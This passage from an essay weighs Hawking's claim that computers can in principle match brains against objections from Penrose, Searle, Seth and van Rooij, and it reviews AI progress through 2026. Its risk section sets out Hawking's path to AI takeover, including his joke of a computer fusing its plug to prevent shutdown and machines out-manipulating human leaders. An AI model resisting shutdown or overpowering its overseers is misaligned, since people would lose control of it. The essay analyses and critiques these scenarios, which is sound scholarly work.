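Hawking made a similar point in Penrose's *The Large, the Small and the Human Mind* (1997). The book grew out of lectures Penrose gave in Cambridge in February 1995 and includes replies from Hawking and the philosophers of science Abner Shimony and Nancy Cartwright. The first lecture, *Space-time and Cosmology* (Penrose, 1995), describes the physical world as emerging from a timeless world of mathematics. Hawking called his own chapter "The objections of an unashamed reductionist" and described himself as a positivist, for whom physical theories are only models that people construct.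 Penrose's belief that mathematical truths exist independently of people makes it easier to think that mathematicians have a special power to perceive them.

Hawking was uneasy when physicists talked about consciousness. He preferred to talk about intelligence, because it can be measured from the outside. This is why his later speeches were about what brains and computers can achieve. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* quotes his joke that Penrose seemed to think consciousness and quantum gravity must be related because both are mysteries.

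Hawking then turned to the earthworm, whose brain he was sure a computer could simulate. He thought this example was enough because Penrose accepted that there was no sharp line between human and animal intelligence. Gödel's theorem, he argued, is irrelevant to worms, which do no mathematics. Natural selection turned brains like theirs into ours by favouring the ability to escape enemies and reproduce, "not the ability to do mathematics", which was an unreliable by-product. The step from worms to people has the same weakness as in his later earthworm argument, since small steps can add up to a difference in kind. The argument is stronger as a reply to Penrose, because a by-product of escaping from predators is unlikely to be an infallible guide to mathematical truth.

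Penrose agreed about natural selection but drew the opposite conclusion. In his 1996 reply to critics, he argued that evolution could hardly have produced a program able to capture everything mathematicians can perceive, because it would have to be extraordinarily sophisticated and would have been useless to our remote ancestors. In his view, evolution favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics. By 2016, according to Aaronson, Penrose was ready to drop Gödel's theorem and rely on this argument alone. Aaronson answered that claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology.

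The argument has a larger gap. Evolution may well have given us a general ability instead of a specialised mathematical one, but that ability could still be computational, since computers can also run general learning procedures. To rule those out, Penrose would need Gödel's theorem again or some other argument.

The disagreement was also about physics. Penrose's argument required the brain to contain a process that no computer can simulate, contrary to the physical Church–Turing thesis. Known physics includes no such process, so he looked for one in a theory that doesn't yet exist, which would explain how the quantum behaviour of very small things gives way to the ordinary behaviour of large ones. He proposed that gravity causes this change, and that the brain uses it in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. According to Nautilus, he answered Hawking's joke by saying their real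 disagreement was over quantum mechanics.

Aaronson admired Penrose for naming a physical property that would make brains different from computers, which he thought almost no other sceptic had done. But quantum mechanics had succeeded for 90 years without the change Penrose wanted, and most neuroscientists explain the brain without quantum effects in microtubules. Such effects would not obviously help explain consciousness either. Aaronson said that a device for solving uncomputable problems seems just as robotic as an ordinary computer. Chalmers likewise asked why quantum events in microtubules should produce experience if computations do not.

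### What AI's new proofs count against

According to *Penrose's Triangles* (Plotnitsky, 1997), Penrose also used chess in the 1997 book, giving two problems that even mediocre players solve easily but that had defeated Deep Thought, a leading chess computer. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The problems showed how differently computers and people played, but they could not have shown a limit on computers, because perfect chess is computable.

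Mathematics is more central to Penrose's argument, and AI's record there changed in 2026. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that on 2 December the company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its AI model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain well-behaved kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space (more than the single point zero) into itself. Claude's paper constructs a transformation that does not. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

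These results refute the view that computers can only repeat or rearrange existing mathematics. They also weaken Penrose's argument from evolution, since Claude is a general-purpose system that people use for many kinds of work besides mathematics, and whatever general ability it has runs on an ordinary computer.

Proofs found by machines don't refute the argument from Gödel's theorem. A proof that passes a computer checker is a proof within a formal system, and Gödel never denied that a machine could find those. Penrose's claim was about truths beyond any system a machine might use. But most human mathematics also fits inside standard formal systems, so if people do have a power beyond computation, they have rarely needed it for the mathematics we admire.

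Penrose's claim about understanding is also unaffected. In a lecture quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Mathematician computer can never rival human mind* (2000), he said that no set of rules fully captures the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), "yet a child can grasp the idea" from a few simple descriptions. He could say that Claude produces correct proofs without grasping anything. Aaronson anticipated this reply: if the computer says that it sees what the axioms describe, and the response is that a person *really* sees it, then the argument no longer relies on Gödel's theorem. It becomes like asking whether a computer can taste a strawberry, which is a reasonable question but not one about what computers can achieve.

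### The Chinese Room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle questioned whether computer programs that answered simple questions about stories, such as what a customer did in a restaurant, understood the stories. Some people took the correct answers as a sign that they did. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with stories and questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know, and the program's rules written in English. By matching shapes as the rules required, he could send out correct answers in Chinese without learning what any of it meant. He argued that the computer does nothing more than this, so it doesn't understand the stories either.

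The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper might. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand a word. Penrose found Searle's argument persuasive for simple programs but not conclusive, because if carrying out a program did produce awareness, the person carrying it out would not necessarily share it. Intuition is also a poor guide here, because the rules for real conversation would fill many libraries, and nobody knows what it would be like to follow them at the speed of speech.

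The outcome of this dispute does not affect Hawking's claim, because Searle's thought experiment starts from the assumption that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. Searle even accepted that a computer could in principle simulate a human brain's activity, which puts him in position B.

Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, nevertheless used the Chinese Room against Hawking in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* (2014), a response to Hawking's warning to the BBC that AI would redesign itself and supersede us. Bishop argued that computers "will never replicate all human cognitive faculties" because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. He relied on Searle for the point about understanding and on Penrose for the one about mathematical insight.

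Bishop's own argument against machine consciousness, called Dancing with Pixies, starts by supposing that running a certain program is enough to make a robot conscious. A running program is a series of physical states that we interpret as the steps of a computation. But a cup of tea also passes through a long series of states, and with enough ingenuity we could match those to the same steps. The tea would then be conscious, and so would nearly everything else. Bishop thought this absurd and concluded that running a program isn't enough for consciousness. Defenders of machine consciousness reply that matching the states afterwards doesn't show that the tea ran the program, because a computer running it would also have responded correctly to different inputs, and the tea would not.

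Bishop's article shows how easily the two kinds of objection are confused. Even if the Chinese Room and Dancing with Pixies arguments succeed, a computer without understanding or consciousness might still redesign itself and outdo us at every task. Only the lack of mathematical insight would limit what it could do, and Bishop relied entirely on Penrose for that argument.

### Does consciousness need a living body?

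Searle said that brains produce minds through their biological "causal powers". Aaronson complained that this merely restates the problem, like saying that a sleeping pill works through its power to cause sleep. In 2025 Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, made a more serious attempt to say what those powers might be.

Seth began by pointing out that a computer's program is separate from its hardware, so one can copy the program to another machine and run it there. Brains have no such clean division. Each time a neuron fires, it slightly changes the connections and chemistry that determine how it will fire next, and all of this is closely tied to the processes that keep the cell alive. If what a brain does can't be separated from what it is, there is less reason to think of the mind as a program that could run on something else.

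Seth's positive argument starts from the theory that brains work by prediction, and that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Many of those signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them in order to keep temperature, blood chemistry and other conditions within the limits that life requires. Seth thinks that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive arise from this regulation, which extends down to single cells that must constantly rebuild themselves to survive. A computer does not have to keep itself alive, so in his view simulating a brain would not make it conscious, any more than simulating a storm makes it wet. Seth presented this as a plausible view, not a proof. He also distinguished consciousness from intelligence, so he could be right about consciousness even if Hawking was right about intelligence.

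The standard reply from *functionalists*, who apply substrate independence to consciousness as well as to abilities, is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. Your behaviour would never change, and you would go on saying that you felt fine. Aaronson reported that his colleagues in computer science then ask whether there is some magical moment at which your consciousness would disappear. If it faded gradually instead, you would be badly wrong about your own experience while reasoning as well as ever, which is hard to believe.

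Seth doubted that such chips are possible. Some neurons may fire partly to deal with the by-products of their own metabolism, so an exact replacement might need a metabolism too. This is a fair objection to a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical signals. But a functionalist can require the chip to calculate the metabolism as well, and nothing Seth described is known to be uncomputable. The chip would then produce the right signals at the right times, though it would need more computation. No test of behaviour could settle the disagreement about whether the person would still feel anything.

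## What does "possible in theory" show about real AI and its dangers?

Hawking's two sentences about brains and computers do not mention danger. He came to that later in the Cambridge speech, when he said that AI could develop a will that conflicts with ours. Taken together with his 2014 remarks to the BBC and the chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, his route from possibility to catastrophe runs:

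1. Superhuman AI is possible in theory.
2. People will build it.
3. It will redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and leave us far behind.
4. Its goals will conflict with ours.
5. We will be unable to stop it.

The claim that there is no deep difference between brains and computers supports only the first of these, and only with the added premise that human brains are not the limit of intelligence. Hawking was mostly careful about this. He used "It therefore follows" only for the possibility, and in Cambridge he said that AI *could* develop a will of its own. He went further with the BBC, saying that once people develop AI, "it would take off on its own and re-design itself", as quoted by The Conversation.

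People will build superhuman AI only if it is possible in practice and they choose to build it. Human brains can design AI, so if Hawking was right, a computer could in theory do it too, and so redesign itself. But progress would speed up only if the machines got better at finding improvements faster than the improvements got harder to find. Hawking borrowed the idea of runaway self-improvement from the mathematician Irving Good, who described it in 1965. Hawking wrote that machines might end up exceeding us by more than we exceed snails, but he gave no reason to think that the acceleration would last that long.

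Speed matters because slow progress would give people time to learn from mistakes. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, also quoted by The Conversation, warned in 1967 that people would probably go from having no serious experience of machine intelligence to living with a very intelligent machine in about a month.

A machine's goals would conflict with ours only if its makers failed to give it the goals they intended. Hawking thought the machine could then harm us without malice, just as someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, he wrote, may flood an anthill without hating ants. The comparison assumes that the machine's goals take no account of us, and his claim about brains doesn't support that assumption. Human brains produce both kindness and cruelty, so a computer that could achieve whatever they do could in theory be kind or cruel.

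Finally, a machine with other goals would be a catastrophe only if it could overpower the people who supply its electricity. Hawking's chapter ends with a joke about this, in which people ask a computer whether there is a God. "There is now," it answers, and fuses the plug. Elsewhere he wrote only that "one can imagine" machines out-manipulating human leaders and subduing us with weapons we can't understand.

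### Is a bare possibility worth worrying about?

In spring 2015 the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, mocked Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk for joining what he called the Church of Singularitarians, whose members believe that superintelligence is probably coming and may dominate us. Floridi agreed that superintelligence could develop, but called this "a mere logical possibility", meaning only that the idea contains no contradiction. He compared it to the possibility that a relative you never heard of has just died and left you $10 million. He also accepted that we would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

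Floridi was right that a possibility alone is no reason for concern. But Hawking's claim about brains and computers was useful as an answer to people who say that superhuman AI cannot exist. Floridi called these people "AItheists" and thought them just as mistaken. Hawking also used "in theory" to mean that the laws of physics allow such a machine, not only that the idea is free of contradiction. Engineers have built many things that were once possible only in this sense, though many others will never be built.

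Floridi himself thought that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". His main reason was that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it, partly because we understand so little about our own brains. This argument was reasonable in 2015 but is much weaker now. Engineers have since trained large networks on data to converse, write software and prove theorems, without first working out how the brain does these things.

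Floridi also observed that machines were dealing with "more and more tasks better than we do" while being no cleverer than a toaster. He took this to show that the machines were not intelligent. That conclusion hardly affects Hawking's claim, which was about what computers can achieve.

### Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

"Possible in principle bakes no bread," the philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that this applies to AI. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is computation, but argue that building human-like AI by learning from data is *intractable*, meaning that the computing required grows impossibly fast as the problem grows. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes 100² steps needs only 10,000, while one that takes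 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs about 10³⁰, or 1 followed by 30 zeros.

Their argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The data consist of situations paired with things that people might do in them, free of errors and bias, and Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows. Ingenia may also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, small enough to fit in the available memory, that behaves as people do slightly more often than chance:

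Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of things people might do in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If people might do two of ten possible things, a random choice succeeds 20% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as n, the length of the situation's description, increases, but not too quickly. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of success.

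The proof that this is intractable works by contradiction, using an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each a string of 0s and 1s labelled 0 or 1. It must say which of two cases holds: some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. Anyone could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the perfect predictor must exist. If repeated attempts all failed, the predictor almost certainly doesn't exist. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. But the puzzle is intractable, so no such method can exist.

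The proof that the puzzle is intractable relies on Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, and on an unproven assumption. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, as it can check a completed sudoku. Hirahara proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, in the sense that a fast method for it would yield fast methods, using random numbers, for every problem in NP. The theorem about Ingenia therefore assumes that at least one problem in NP has no such method. This assumption is at least as strong as the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

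The theorem does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under that hypothesis, a standard NP problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and this makes one of the paper's conclusions less secure. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that scaling up to situations of human complexity would consume an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that, because the time needed to solve a problem can outgrow n², n³ and every other fixed power of n while still growing far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

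Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identified a more serious problem within weeks, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof runs Ingenia's method on examples from the puzzle, but the method was supposed to work only on examples of human behaviour. It could do that and still fail on the puzzle. The proof is valid if the method has to work on almost any data, but then it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

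Guerzhoy pointed out that the same reasoning would also prove things that are false. If we replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs, which they have done successfully since 2012. It would also show that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behavior is highly structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and a learning method suited to such structure may succeed where a blind search would not. A defender of the theorem might argue that people can carry out any procedure, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict. Guerzhoy replied that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for complicated procedures. If the training data include their intermediate steps, or code for the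 procedure, the learning problem may become easy.

He did not claim to have proved that human-like AI is tractable, and nobody has. But his objection succeeds against the theorem as van Rooij and colleagues apply it. Language models are also evidence against their argument, because they learn to predict the next word in text that people wrote and do this far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI looks human-like only in undemanding tests and would go wrong in "exponentially many situations". That might be true of existing systems, but without the theorem they need separate evidence for it.

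Even if the theorem were repaired, it would limit only the copying of human behaviour. Hawking's claim was about matching what people can do, and a program that found a better proof or wrote better software than any person would not have to behave like a person.

### Hawking's forecast and the AI of 2026

Hawking gave no date in the Cambridge speech, but that week he told an audience at Imperial College London that AI was likely to surpass humans in the next 100 years, according to Felix's *Professor Hawking visits Imperial* (2016). Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that he had said much the same in London in 2015, adding that "we need to make sure the computers have goals aligned with ours".

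In the posthumous chapter, Hawking based the figure on Moore's law, which he described as a doubling of computers' speed and memory every eighteen months. If that continues, he argued, computers are likely to overtake us within a century. A hundred years of such doublings would make them about 100 billion billion times as powerful. Floridi had already objected to arguments of this kind with a joke from The Economist. The average turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, and at that rate turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential often levels off. More computing power also doesn't amount to more intelligence, since a faster computer running a bad program still gets the wrong answer.

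Even so, Hawking's forecast looks too cautious, for reasons that have little to do with Moore's law. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) lists four drivers of recent progress: training on vast amounts of data, rewarding models for successful attempts, letting them compute for longer before answering, and software that lets them act as agents. He compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) had underestimated AI the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it.

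Todd was more optimistic than most, and expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, by the end of 2026. It reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate. It reached that level in April. But most forecasters correctly predicted that there would be no large effects on economic output or employment.

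In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith argue that many AI benchmarks are unreliable because the questions were badly made, leaked into the training data, or became targets for companies to optimise. They also argue that machines will never cope with open-ended surroundings, because people are complex systems whose behaviour no achievable model can capture. Leaked answers can't explain this year's mathematical proofs, because nobody had the answers beforehand. But mathematical results can be checked by computer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks that can be checked this way and on open-ended ones. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on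 how fast people and organisations change.

The evidence on self-improvement, the step Hawking feared most, is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The News International reported that by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Hawking described AI redesigning itself without human help, which does not happen in either account.

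Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thinks the first half of Hawking's conclusion may come true very soon. According to Digg, in November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. He uses the term to mean, roughly, AI that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. Such an AI would emulate human intelligence in Hawking's sense, and exceeding it across most tasks would be a further step. Computers already exceed nearly everyone at mathematics and much programming, but they have not yet overtaken us in general. Hawking's forecast will have been correct if they do so before about 2115.

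### Two other views of the danger

People who agreed with Hawking about what machines could do did not always share his fear. In 2001 he had suggested that people should keep up with computers by improving their own DNA and by connecting their brains to machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, agreed that machines would overtake biological brains but thought genetic engineering hopelessly slow. By the time the first engineered children grew up, he wrote, machines would already be past the human level. He favoured connecting brains to computers, using tiny robots that would communicate with neurons, but expected even this to keep people level only until about the middle of the century. After that, almost all of a combined mind would be machine. (Hawking returned to this half of his proposal in his last book, where he called brain–computer interfaces the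 future of communication.)

Kurzweil did not regard any of this as a defeat. He reasoned that machine intelligence would derive from human intelligence, so our civilisation would be "taking the next step in evolution". He thought that we could shape AI to reflect human values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are". That consensus would be hard to reach, and engineers would still have to get machines to adopt the values. Kurzweil therefore needed a premise about goals as much as Hawking did, and gave no more support for his. Scientists have not yet reverse engineered even a worm's brain, so his expectation that they would finish reverse engineering the human brain by about 2031 also looks doubtful.

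Margaret Boden, a pioneer in the study of AI and the mind, spoke at the Cambridge launch on the same evening as Hawking. She was enthusiastic about AI's uses, but said that it "has limitations, which present grave dangers given uncritical use", according to the University of Cambridge. She worried that people would trust machines with work the machines do badly, which was almost the reverse of Hawking's worry. Bishop also thought that limited machines could be dangerous. The Conversation's article gives an example in which software mishears a spoken instruction, a bad automatic translation makes the error worse, and another machine acts on the result. Hawking recognised this kind of danger too. In his last book he recalled the stock-market "Flash Crash" of 2010, which he blamed on computerised trading, and asked what a similar accident would look like with weapons.

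Such accidents can happen whether or not computers can ever match a brain, and so can most of the dangers Hawking listed in Cambridge. Autonomous weapons, new means of oppression and economic disruption all require machines that are good at particular jobs, and people willing to use them. Only the danger of an AI whose own will prevails over ours depends on how capable machines can become.
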